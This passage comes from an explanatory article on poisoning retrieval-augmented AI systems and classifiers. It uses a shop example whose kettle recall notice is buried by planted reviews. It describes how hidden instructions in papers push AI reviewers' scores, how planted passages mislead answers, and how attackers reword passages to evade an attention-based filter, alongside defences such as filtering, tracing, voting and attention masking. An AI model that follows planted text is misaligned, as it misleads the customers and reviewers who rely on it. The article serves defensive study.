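| 2 | 17% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 32 | 30% |
| 64 | 35% |

The chunks weren't all equally likely to cause a false alarm. The 14% rate applies to the safe test texts, some of which come from tests of excessive caution and deliberately resemble unsafe text. Most other chunks contained only filler that had passed a screening, and on a rough calculation each added about 0.4%. If all 64 chunks had had an independent 14% chance, at least one false alarm would have been almost certain. Real listings haven't been screened this way, so their false alarms could accumulate faster. Smaller chunks produced more false alarms, and splitting the longest inputs into 512 pieces of 64 words gave a false-alarm rate of 75%.

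An operator can raise the per-chunk score needed to flag a longer document, but this will miss some weaker evidence. Operators can also recheck uncertain cases with a better model. Kramár and colleagues used a cheap probe for the clear cases and passed the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, though the difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

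Chunking can also separate facts that matter only together. If the listing's title names the Alder 2 and the serial number comes 3,000 words later, neither chunk alone identifies a recalled kettle. Repeating the title at the top of every chunk would fix this example, but not cases where the classifier has to combine two details from different pages.

### Planted text that steers the label

Dilution requires a lot of text, though none of it has to mention the label. An attacker can instead plant a passage that tells the model which label to give, and a single sentence may be enough. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with AI systems that review scientific papers, after reports that some authors were hiding instructions in their submissions. The AI reviewer's rating acts as a label for the whole paper, and the paper's author wrote the text being rated.

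Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed three versions of each paper: one without planted text, one with a short passage that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and one with a passage that criticised the paper and asked for low scores. The table gives the share of ratings that favoured acceptance and, in the last column, the share that weren't on the conference's scale.

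| Model | No planted text | Planted praise | Planted criticism | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
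| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

Human reviewers gave favourable ratings 43% of the time, but most models already accepted nearly everything, so planted praise could hardly raise their acceptance rates. Planted criticism is therefore the better test, and it reduced five models' acceptance rates to zero.

The planted text hardly changed the ratings from Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, but more than half of their ratings were invalid, often a 4, which the scale does not include. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may also make a model easier to manipulate. A classifier that resists planted text only because it follows instructions badly is of little use to an operator.

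Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found a much weaker effect with GPT-5-mini. On 1,441 papers, a hidden general instruction to write a positive review raised the average rating only from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10. An instruction to give a specific rating worked better. GPT-5-mini then gave a 10 in 30% of cases, a score it never gave otherwise, and the older GPT-4o-mini gave a 10 in about 57%.

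The two studies used different hidden texts and review instructions. Keuper put the planted passage at the start of the input, before the paper. Zhu and colleagues told the model to be critical and supplied an example paper for each rating, which may have anchored its judgement. Their results therefore don't show whether GPT-5-mini is resistant. In Pandey and Bhujang's security-log study, too, the attack's success depended on the form of the planted text.

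Repeating the instruction made almost no difference. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of copies from three to nine, the average rating went from 7.29 to 7.25. They conclude that the model either follows such an instruction or doesn't. Dilution, by contrast, depends on the amount of text, so a limit on document length would help against it but not against a single planted sentence.

Newer models differ widely in how vulnerable they are to hidden instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) hid a general instruction in 898 papers and tested 12 models. For each model, they measured the share of papers originally scored below 8 out of 10 that scored at least 8 with the instruction. On ICLR 2023 papers, this share was 69% to 71% for three Gemini Flash models and 92% for GPT-4o-mini, but no more than 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and three models from the GPT-5 family.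 GPT-4o-mini's share fell to 26% on ICLR 2025 papers, so a model's vulnerability can also depend on the documents.

The resistant models did no better at preserving criticism, as the number of negative remarks fell in 33% to 41% of their reviews and in 31% to 33% of the Gemini models' reviews. Some of this may be ordinary variation; Li and colleagues don't report how much two reviews of the same unaltered paper differ. If the effect is real, a model can give the same rating and still soften the criticism that a human editor reads.

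Reading a document as an image prevents some of these attacks. In tests by Keuper, tools that read text from the page image did not pick up white or tiny text, while tools that extracted the text stored in the file passed it on. But a planted sentence that is visible on the page reaches the model either way.

### Sorting email, documents and reports

Suppose the shop also uses a classifier to sort customer emails into "urgent" and "routine". A customer replies to a long thread about a delivery and adds two lines saying that the kettle's handle came off and burned her. The quoted messages can dilute those two lines even though nobody is attacking the shop. The software should classify the new message, the quoted messages and each attachment separately. Splitting the email along its own structure is less likely to cut a complaint in half than splitting it after a fixed number of words.

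Flagging a document because of one piece makes sense when that piece is enough to justify the flag, as with a mention of a burn or a recalled serial number. It doesn't suit judgements about the whole document, such as whether an inspection report is thorough, because a good report can contain a weak paragraph.

Chunking also limits a planted instruction to its own chunk. If the instruction tells the classifier to output "permitted", the serial number in another chunk can still trigger the right label. But chunking lets anyone who can write in a document get it flagged. A competitor could post a false recall claim under another reseller's product, and that one chunk would get the whole listing labelled "recalled goods". Staff should see which chunk caused the flag before they remove anything.

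The most serious error is labelling an urgent email "routine", because staff may never read it. The shop can check for this by reading a random sample of the emails labelled "routine". If 1% of them are urgent, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Sorting the sample by length would show whether long emails are mislabelled more often. The check would probably miss a single email whose label an attacker had manipulated.

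## Filtering out and tracing planted passages

The shop can act against planted reviews at four stages: before they enter the collection, after the search retrieves them, while the model answers, and after someone notices a bad answer. A filter has to catch nearly all the planted reviews, since removing only some of them recovers little accuracy. It also has to keep the recall notice, which is difficult because a good notice and a planted review are both short, closely match the customer's question and disagree with most other text about the kettle.

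### Controls on the collection

Only 4 of the 56 defence studies surveyed by Xu and colleagues act mainly on the document collection, although most of the attack studies target it. Injection detectors and better-trained models don't keep planted text out of a collection, so Xu and colleagues conclude that a secure system must also check what enters the collection and where it came from.

The simplest control is to restrict who can write where. If the shop keeps its notices and manuals in a collection that only staff can edit, and keeps reviews in a separate one, the reseller can write only in the reviews. The shop's software should also record each passage's account, date and source, and must store this record outside the text so that a reviewer can't forge it. The record doesn't show whether a review is true, but once staff catch one planted review, they can find everything else that account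 has posted.

With these records, the shop can let reviews fill at most c of the k places, which leaves at least k − c for other documents. With k = 10 and c = 3, the recall notice reaches the model as long as it ranks among the top seven of the shop's own passages, no matter how many reviews the reseller posts. A limit per account would be much weaker, since the reseller can open more accounts. But a customer who asks what buyers think of the kettle gets an answer based on three reviews instead of ten.

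The shop can also remove near-duplicates, which it can find, for example, by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. This catches copied reviews, but a language model can easily write five reviews that make the same claim in different words. If each has 40 distinct words and any two share 30, their overlap is only 0.6. Two genuine recall notices written from one template could have 100 distinct words each and share 98, an overlap of 0.96. Deleting one could remove the only list of affected serial numbers, so the shop should exempt its own documents.

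None of these controls stops a single, originally worded review from reaching the model, and CorruptRAG needs only one.

### Filters that check each passage

Some filters look for unnatural text, but planted passages often read fluently. *Through the Stealth Lens* compares several filters on 100 questions about current events, with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten search results and GPT-4o as the answering model. The attack succeeded 27% of the time without a defence. The rate was 28% after removing the passage with the highest perplexity, the one a language model found hardest to predict. A warning in the prompt about misleading passages reduced the rate to 24%.

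Removing the passage that a reranking model rated most relevant worked better, reducing the attack's success rate to 11%. An ordinary reranker would have moved that passage up, but planted passages can evidently match a question suspiciously well.

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a filter called FilterRAG on the same observation. It has five steps:

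1. The search retrieves more candidate passages than the answering model will read.
2. A small language model answers the question from each candidate alone.
3. The software combines the question with that answer and counts how often matching words occur in the candidate. Words with similar meanings also count as matches.
4. It divides this count by the number of different words in the candidate.
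5. It discards candidates that score 0.2 or more and passes the best k of the rest to the answering model.

For a candidate $d$, question $q$ and trial answer $a$, the score is

$$\text{density}(d)=\frac{\sum_{w\in(q\oplus a)\cap d}\mathrm{Freq}(w,d)}{\mathrm{UniqueWords}(d)}$$

Suppose a planted review has 25 different words and 10 matches. It scores 0.4, so the filter discards it. A manual page with 200 different words and 12 matches scores 0.06 and stays. But a brief recall notice with 40 different words and 12 matches scores 0.3, so the filter discards that too.

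A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the fixed limit with a trained classifier. The classifier also uses perplexity, the raw number of matches and the probability that the small model assigned to its trial answer.

Edemacu and colleagues tested both versions with two planted and two genuine candidates per question. The answering model read two of the four. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, with attack success rate first and accuracy second in each cell.

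| Condition | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9% / 91% | 5% / 87% | 2% / 83% |
| PoisonedRAG, no filter | 93% / 0% | 83% / 13% | 86% / 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, FilterRAG | 9% / 82% | 8% / 84% | 3% / 77% |
| PoisonedRAG, ML-FilterRAG | 9% / 90% | 8% / 83% | 3% / 80% |

Both filters reduced the attack's success rate to near the rate at which GPT-4o gives the attacker's answer without an attack. In Edemacu and colleagues' main results, accuracy differs from that of an unattacked system by up to 16 points, with the largest gap for Llama 3 on MS MARCO. They conclude that accuracy stays within 0.2%, but that figure is the smallest gap in those results.

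The test also made the filters' task easier. The candidates always included exactly two genuine passages for a filter to pass on, whereas in a real attack they may include none. ML-FilterRAG's classifier had also trained on similar planted texts, apparently written for the same questions.

FilterRAG depends heavily on the limit in step 5. With GPT-4 on MS MARCO, the results were:

| Limit | Planted share of context | Attack success | Accuracy |
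|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 20% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 54% | 28% |

At a limit of 0.1, hardly any planted text reached the model, but accuracy was 22 points lower than at 0.2 because the filter also discarded genuine passages. The best limit for these short questions may not suit a shop's notices and reviews.

### Why looking for similar passages misses a single one

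Other filters compare the retrieved passages with one another. Five reviews that make the same claim will have similar vectors, so software can measure the similarity of every pair and remove any tight cluster. With m planted passages, m(m − 1)/2 pairs could reveal them, which is ten pairs when m = 5, one when m = 2 and none when m = 1.

A single planted passage therefore forms no cluster, but the genuine passages might. If the shop keeps three differently worded recall notices, they could be the most similar passages in the results, and the filter would remove them and leave the planted review. The opposite rule, removing the passage least like the others, is no safer, because it would probably remove a single recall notice among nine reviews.

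Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measured how often agreement between genuine passages causes false alarms. Their method, TRACE, looks for influential words that recur across passages, and it runs before the model writes an answer. For each passage, it computes how strongly every token affects the probability of a fixed phrase $y$ that introduces an answer:

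$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\big\rVert_2$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. It keeps a phrase that recurs in enough passages. It then repeats the calculation with that phrase in place of $y$ and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur. These words often reveal the attacker's answer.

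In tests with five retrieved passages, TRACE flagged an attack only if a phrase recurred in four of them and passed the second check in three. With these thresholds, it detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. In 51 tests on 17 clean questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, it raised 20 false alarms (39%). Adding genuine documents to outnumber planted ones may therefore make such a detector less reliable.

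Chen and colleagues state that attacks with a single planted document are outside TRACE's scope. They argue that planting fewer passages makes an attack less effective, but CorruptRAG's success with one passage is a strong counterexample. They recommend TRACE only for initial screening. If ten of 10,000 questions were under attack, TRACE's detection and false-alarm rates would produce about nine correct alarms and 1,300 false ones.

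At its most sensitive setting, TRACE took about one second per question with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with nine for RAGForensics, which prompts a language model to look for the passages responsible for a bad answer. But TRACE needs access to the model's internals, so anyone using a hosted model would have to run it on a different model.

### The attention-based filter

The filter in *Through the Stealth Lens* can detect a single planted passage because it looks for unusual influence on the answer instead of similarity between passages. The model first writes an answer of $l$ tokens. $A[i,j]$ is the attention from answer token $i$ to input token $j$, averaged over all heads and layers. The filter adds up the attention to the $\alpha$ most attended tokens in each passage $z_t$:

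$$\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\ \sum_{j\in\mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z_t)}A[i,j]$$

Dividing by the total for all $k$ passages gives the normalised passage attention score (NPAS), here as a percentage:

$$\mathrm{NPAS}(z_t)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_i)}$$

Counting only the top 5 or 10 tokens prevents long passages from scoring higher just because of their length. Operators can also count every token ($\alpha=\infty$).

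The filter computes the variance of the passages' scores. The researchers set a limit of 26.2, which is one standard deviation above the average variance for clean passages. If the variance is above that limit, the filter removes the passage with the highest score and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance falls to the limit or when it has removed the largest share of passages that the operator thinks an attacker could control.

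With ten passages, the average score is 10%. If one passage scores $x$% and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is $(x-10)^2/9$. The filter therefore removes that passage when it receives more than about 25% of the total attention.

The next table shows attack success rates on the current-events questions before and after filtering, with one planted passage among ten and every token counted. GPT-4o doesn't expose its attention, so the researchers computed its scores with Mistral 7B.

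| Attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 27% → 2% | 88% → 5% | 33% → 7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 23% → 9% | 17% → 7% | 27% → 9% |
| RAG Paradox | 35% → 4% | 40% → 2% | 45% → 5% |
| CorruptRAG | 18% → 7% | 63% → 39% | 12% → 5% |

The filter reduced every attack success rate, but CorruptRAG still succeeded against Llama 2 more than a third of the time. Counting only the top five tokens reduced that rate to 15%, so the best setting depends on the attack. Even without the filter, CorruptRAG succeeded far less often against GPT-4o than in its inventors' tests, which used five passages from a fixed collection instead of ten search results.

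The filter works only if planted passages are in the minority and at least two genuine passages support the right answer. If planted passages fill most of the context, several of them receive high scores and the variance stays low. A limit on reviews would help prevent this. If the recall notice is the only passage that answers the question, it may receive the most attention, and the filter may remove it.

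*Through the Stealth Lens* acknowledges that no filter of this kind can settle a conflict between one correct and one planted passage without outside information. The shop has such information in its records of where each passage came from, and could use those records to stop the filter from removing the shop's own notices.

### What wrongly removed passages cost

Without an attack, the attention-based filter removed at least one genuine passage for 24% of questions on average, and for 36% on NQ. Losing one of several passages that give the right answer often does no harm. Accuracy fell by 4% to 6% on average, but Mistral and Llama 2 lost 9 to 16 points when the passages came from Wikipedia and the filter counted only the top five tokens.

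Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. On the current-events questions, the filter lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 69.8% to 63.0% when there was no attack, and raised it from 55.6% to 61.4% under PoisonedRAG. If a fraction $p$ of questions is under attack, the filter improves average accuracy only when

$$5.8\,p>6.8\,(1-p)$$

That requires attacks on more than 54% of questions. For Llama 2 and planted instructions, the same calculation gives 8%, because the undefended model almost always failed. Few shops would face attacks on even 8% of questions.

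Average accuracy counts all errors equally, though, and telling a customer that a dangerous kettle is safe is much worse than getting its colour wrong. The shop could use the filter only for safety questions, or have it alert staff instead of deleting passages.

### Tracing a bad answer

Once someone reports a bad answer, staff can try to find the passages responsible, and speed matters less at this stage. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to find them.

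The simplest way to trace a bad answer to a planted passage is to give the model one passage at a time and measure how likely it is to produce the same answer. Another is to remove one passage at a time from the full set and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. The second method fails when several planted passages make the same claim, because the model still gives the bad answer after one is removed.

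A third method computes each passage's Shapley value, its average effect when added to different selections of the other passages. With $N$ random orderings, the value for a passage $T$ is approximately

$$\phi(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N}\Big[p(O\mid S_b\cup\{T\})-p(O\mid S_b)\Big]$$

$O$ is the bad answer, and $S_b$ is the set of passages that come before $T$ in ordering $b$. Scoring every passage this way takes a long time when there are hundreds, so TracLLM starts by scoring groups. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it scores eight groups of 25, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats the process with the halves. After six rounds, five single passages remain.

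TracLLM also averages only the largest fifth of the effects, because some passages matter only in combination with others. Finally, it scores each passage by all three methods and uses the highest score.

The next table shows results for 50 retrieved NQ passages, including up to five planted by PoisonedRAG, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model. Each method flagged five passages.

| Method | Flagged passages that were planted | Seconds per answer |
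|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 89% | 144 |
| Shapley values for single passages | 82% | 152 |
| Each passage alone | 87% | 1.8 |
| Each passage removed in turn | 24% | 33 |
| Model cites its own sources | 74% | 0.9 |

Testing each passage alone was almost as accurate as TracLLM and about 80 times faster. But when two planted passages misled the model only in combination, TracLLM found 91% of them, while testing each passage alone found 36%. Asking the model to cite its sources is fast but easy to manipulate. GPT-4o cited 88% of the planted passages on NQ, but only 50% when each one included a request not to cite it.

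When each question had one planted passage, TracLLM found it 92% of the time, compared with 78% for testing each passage alone. But TracLLM always flags five passages, so at least four of them were genuine, and staff should read the flagged passages before deleting any. In a test with three planted passages per question, removing all flagged passages reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% rate without an attack.

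Deleting a whole passage also deletes any genuine text in it. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, try to identify the exact words that caused a bad answer. Their software logs the prompt behind every answer. To find the words, it hides part of the prompt that led to the bad answer, runs the model again and checks whether the answer changes. It starts with whole passages, moves on to sentences and phrases, and then repeatedly halves the best candidate.

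In Cui and Liu's example, a model names Sydney as Australia's capital although one passage gives the right answer. Hiding the planted claim that Sydney is the capital has the strongest effect, so the method narrows its search to that claim. To measure accuracy, they divide the number of correctly marked characters by the number that are marked, planted or both. If a method marks 100 characters and 90 of them belong to a 120-character planted claim, it scores 90/130, or 0.69.

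Cui and Liu tested five attacks and six models, and report that their method best balanced finding planted text with leaving genuine text unmarked. An easy case needs one extra run of the model, and limits on the search keep hard cases to roughly a hundred. TracLLM needs several hundred runs for 50 passages. Cui and Liu's method also works with hosted models because it only needs their answers.

Neither method handles omissions well. Cui and Liu's search starts from a wrong answer that appears in a retrieved passage. For long outputs, Wang and colleagues suggest tracing each factual statement separately. If the monthly summary leaves out the recall, it contains no false statement to trace.

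### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a filter works can write text to avoid it. Of the filters described here, only the one in *Through the Stealth Lens* faced an attack designed to evade it. The researchers started with successful PoisonedRAG passages and repeatedly changed their wording to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_1+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_2$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is low when the model is likely to give the attacker's answer, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the variance of the passages' attention scores. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1. The rewritten passages succeeded against the filter on 10% to 35% of questions, averaging 22%, depending on the model, dataset and search method.

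*Through the Stealth Lens* argues that the rewritten passages still succeed less often against a filtered system than attacks do against an unfiltered one. But on NQ, ordinary PoisonedRAG succeeded against unfiltered Mistral only 9% of the time, while the rewritten passages succeeded against filtered Mistral 25% and 35% of the time. These rates aren't fairly comparable, because the tests of rewritten passages used only 20 questions per dataset and favoured questions on which an earlier attack had worked.

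The attacker in these tests also knew the exact question, the other retrieved passages and the model's internals, and needed 1.7 to 5.2 hours of computing per question. The time alone wouldn't deter a reseller who needs just one good review and can write it weeks ahead. Getting the same information is a bigger obstacle, especially if the shop uses a hosted model.

FilterRAG is probably easier to evade. If a planted review has ten matching words among 25 distinct words, adding 30 unrelated words reduces its score from 0.4 to 0.18, below the limit. The extra words might also lower its search rank, but Edemacu and colleagues didn't test such changes. They found that when the filter counted only exact word matches, 42% of the passages reaching the model were planted, so a filter that measures similarity of meaning poorly would miss synonyms. An attacker can evade TRACE by planting fewer passages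 than its threshold requires, and perhaps by wording the false answer differently in each one.

A proof by Wang and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect tracing to hold up better. TracLLM with Shapley values always finds the responsible passages if two conditions hold. The bad answer must appear either only when all of those passages are present or whenever at least one is, and TracLLM must flag at least as many passages as there are responsible ones. This suggests that a planted passage should be harder to hide from tracing the more reliably it produces the bad answer. However, real models don't follow such strict rules, and the 13 attacks in the tests were existing ones, not designed to evade TracLLM.

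Limits based on a passage's origin don't depend on its wording. If the shop allows only three reviews in the context, a reseller who knows the limit still can't add a fourth. But those three can discredit the recall notice unless the shop also masks attention between documents or otherwise limits what each passage can do.

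## Limiting the influence of any one passage

A planted review can be so close to the recall notice in subject and wording that no search step reliably separates them. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives the example of a passage that puts Mount Everest in Spain. A search can't distinguish it from a passage that correctly puts the mountain between Nepal and Tibet, because both are about where Everest is. The defence therefore has to come later, when the model writes its answer. Defences at that stage try to limit the influence of planted text that is already in the context.

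### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which uses a strategy called isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question several times, reading a different passage each time, and software then combines the answers. A planted review can spoil only the answer based on it, because the model never reads it together with the recall notice. Checking a long listing in chunks isolates text in the same way, but a single chunk can decide the label.

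For multiple-choice questions, the software counts votes. Suppose ten passages produce seven votes for the right answer, one for a rival and two refusals to answer. At worst, each planted passage replaces one that produced a correct vote and adds a vote for the rival, so the lead shrinks by two. One planted passage makes the vote 6 to 2, two make it 5 to 3, and three produce a 4 to 4 tie.

The general rule counts only the votes of the genuine passages that remain after $k'$ planted ones have taken their places. If the leading answer has $v_1$ of these votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, the result is certain to stand when

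$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

With two planted passages, the remaining genuine votes are 5 to 1, and the lead of 4 is more than the two votes the attacker can add. With three, the genuine votes are 4 to 1, and a lead of 3 is not enough. The rule holds whatever the planted passages contain, so an attacker who knows the whole system can't overturn a safe result with better wording. The outcome is often better than the worst case because planted passages push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones. If the two passages that gave no answer ranked last, three planted passages would leave the vote at 6 to 4.

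The rule can't break a tie between a single recall notice and one planted review. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method can work from the passages alone unless useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones. The shop can arrange this by letting at most three reviews into the context and including four passages from its own files that each state the recall. Those four will win the vote, provided no other genuine passage contradicts them.

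### Combining answers in free text

Free-text answers are harder to count, since two of them can agree in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. For short answers, a keyword must occur in at least

$$\mu=\min(0.2\,n,\;3)$$

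answers, where $n$ is the number of passages from which the model could answer at all. If $n$ is ten, a keyword needs two answers, so one planted passage can't introduce a new word by itself. If $n$ is five or less, one answer is enough. In the shop's case, only the notice and the review might give an answer, and the keywords of both would survive.

A second method works while the model is writing. For each possible next token, the software adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when it reads each passage alone. No probability exceeds 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, whereas the keyword method works with any model.

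Xiang and colleagues tested both methods on two 7-billion-parameter models, with ten web passages per question, one of them planted. The methods guaranteed correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions about current events, but to only 26% to 38% of questions that called for short free-text answers.

Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case. With Mistral 7B and the keyword method, the guarantee covered 38% of the current-events questions, but the system answered 72% correctly under attack. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

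| Model and questions | Planted command, no defence | False claim, no defence | Planted command, keywords | False claim, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, current events | 66% | 80% | 15% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B, NQ | 85% | 37% | 11% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, current events | 97% | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, NQ | 93% | 38% | 10% | 9% |

The defence worked about equally well against commands and false claims, because it counts answers and doesn't need to recognise an attack. It made the system 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. The slowdown is less than tenfold because each run reads only one passage.

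### When no single passage has the answer

Suppose a customer gives her kettle's serial number and asks whether the kettle is safe. The manual explains how to read the month of manufacture from the number, and the recall notice covers kettles made in March. Neither passage alone answers the question, so a model that reads them separately would refuse to answer both times.

Xiang and colleagues focus on questions that don't require combining passages and leave the others to future work. They suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones, which would work here if the software first looked up the month and then checked whether the recall covers that month.

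RobustRAG can also read passages in small groups. Without an attack, Mistral lost no accuracy on current-events questions with groups of three, but lost 7 points when the second method read each passage alone. However, ten passages make only four such groups, and two planted passages can spoil half of them. The two passages the customer needs must also be in the same group. If their ranks were random, the chance of this would be one in nine with pairs, one in five with groups of three and four in nine with two groups of five.

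Voting suits summaries even less. The shop's monthly summary covers hundreds of documents, and only one of them is the recall notice. For long answers, Xiang and colleagues require a keyword to appear in as many as four answers, a threshold that a fact reported in one document would never reach. The defence would then remove the recall even without an attack. In their long-form test, which asked for short biographies, the keyword method lowered Mistral's quality score from 78 to 65 out of 100 without an attack.

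### Keeping the largest consistent set

A successor, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), loses less information. It also has the model answer from each passage alone, but it uses these answers only to choose passages. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and if two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. Finally, the first model reads the chosen passages together and writes its answer.

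The next table compares the methods using GPT-4o-mini and ten passages. Each cell gives the result without an attack, then with a command planted in the first passage, then with one planted in the last. The first two columns are percentages of correct answers, and the third is a quality score out of 100.

| Method | Current events | NQ | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 / 49 / 64 | 67 / 31 / 41 | 81 / 66 / 10 |
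| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 / 68 / 70 | 60 / 58 / 59 | 61 / 60 / 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 / 76 | 66 / 60 / 65 | 80 / 78 / 79 |

ReliabilityRAG's output was almost as good as ordinary RAG's, including in biographies. It probably wouldn't help the customer with the serial number, though. In these experiments, the software discarded any passage that wasn't enough by itself for the model to answer the question, so it would discard both the manual page and the notice.

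The main proof by Shen and colleagues assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are planted and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With a perfect checker, the method would work whenever fewer than half were planted. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for a filter that looks for outliers in a model's internal states. This guarantee also requires planted passages to be in the minority.

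Preferring higher-ranked passages makes sense for web search, where companies have spent two decades making rankings hard to manipulate. The shop's own search has no such protection, but the method accepts any order of reliability, so the shop could put its notices at the top. The recall notice would then beat one contradicting review. Two reviews that agreed would still win, because they would form a larger set and the order only breaks ties.

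A second version gives reliability more weight. It repeatedly draws small samples of passages, picking the more reliable ones more often, and compares the resulting answers. If the notice had half of the total weight, three quarters of two-passage samples would include it, but a review drawn into the same sample could still mislead the model.

### Blocking attention between documents

These methods run the model many times. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) introduces Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG), which instead changes how the model reads all the documents in a single run.

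Normally, each layer of the model computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from earlier tokens. If a planted review comes before the recall notice, the vectors for the notice's words already contain information from the review when the model starts to answer. A claim in the review that the maker has withdrawn the recall can therefore change how the model represents the notice.

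SDAG prevents this with a mask, a table of ones and zeros that determines which tokens can draw on which. For a token at position $r$ and another at position $c$,

$$A_{r,c}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le r \text{ and } (c\in B_T \text{ or } r\in B_C)\\ 1 & \text{if } c\le r \text{ and both are in the same document}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$B_T$ is the operator's instructions, and $B_C$ is the question and any other context. A token in a document can attend to the instructions and to earlier parts of that document, but not to other documents. The question and the answer can still attend to everything. Developers can apply the mask without retraining the model, but they need access to the model's attention mechanism, which rules out most hosted models.

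Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They created the planted documents with the PoisonedRAG method and placed them directly among the retrieved ones, so the results don't depend on whether a search would have found them. The table shows attack success, then accuracy, when one of five documents is planted.

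| Model | Attention | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Ordinary | 68% / 15% | 47% / 54% | 41% / 33% |
| Llama 8B | SDAG | 41% / 23% | 20% / 69% | 17% / 37% |
| Qwen 7B | Ordinary | 74% / 15% | 53% / 51% | 50% / 29% |
| Qwen 7B | SDAG | 52% / 20% | 32% / 61% | 25% / 36% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 78% / 14% | 63% / 58% | 55% / 32% |
| Mistral 7B | SDAG | 52% / 22% | 35% / 63% | 26% / 40% |

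The attack's success rate fell by 21 to 29 points, while accuracy rose by only 4 to 15. With ten documents on NQ, the attack's success rate against Llama fell from 36% to 10%, but accuracy rose only from 35% to 37%. In many cases the model evidently gave a different wrong answer instead of the attacker's. That may be enough for the reseller if the answer doesn't mention the recall.

Accuracy also rose on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles. The model can still combine documents when attention between them is blocked, because the answer's tokens can attend to all of them. For the same reason, a review that calls the notice outdated can still influence the answer. These results don't show how well SDAG would work against CorruptRAG, whose passages make a similar claim.

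It is also unclear why SDAG works. Dekel and colleagues placed the single planted document last, just before the question. Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the planted document couldn't have affected how the model processed the genuine ones, even without SDAG's mask. SDAG must have helped in some other way in this test, perhaps by preventing the planted document's tokens from attending to the genuine documents. Dekel and colleagues report similar results with the planted document at the start or in a random position.

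Planting more documents weakened the defence. The next table gives attack success and accuracy for Llama on NQ with ten documents. RAGDefender is a filter that relies on similarities between documents.

| Planted documents | Ordinary attention | SDAG | RAGDefender | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% / 35% | 10% / 37% | 18% / 35% | 6% / 31% |
| 2 | 47% / 27% | 24% / 28% | 19% / 35% | 12% / 31% |
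| 3 | 55% / 20% | 43% / 20% | 20% / 38% | 14% / 34% |

SDAG did better than RAGDefender against one planted document, but RAGDefender did better against two or three. Using both gave the lowest attack success in every row, but accuracy was 4 points lower than with RAGDefender alone.

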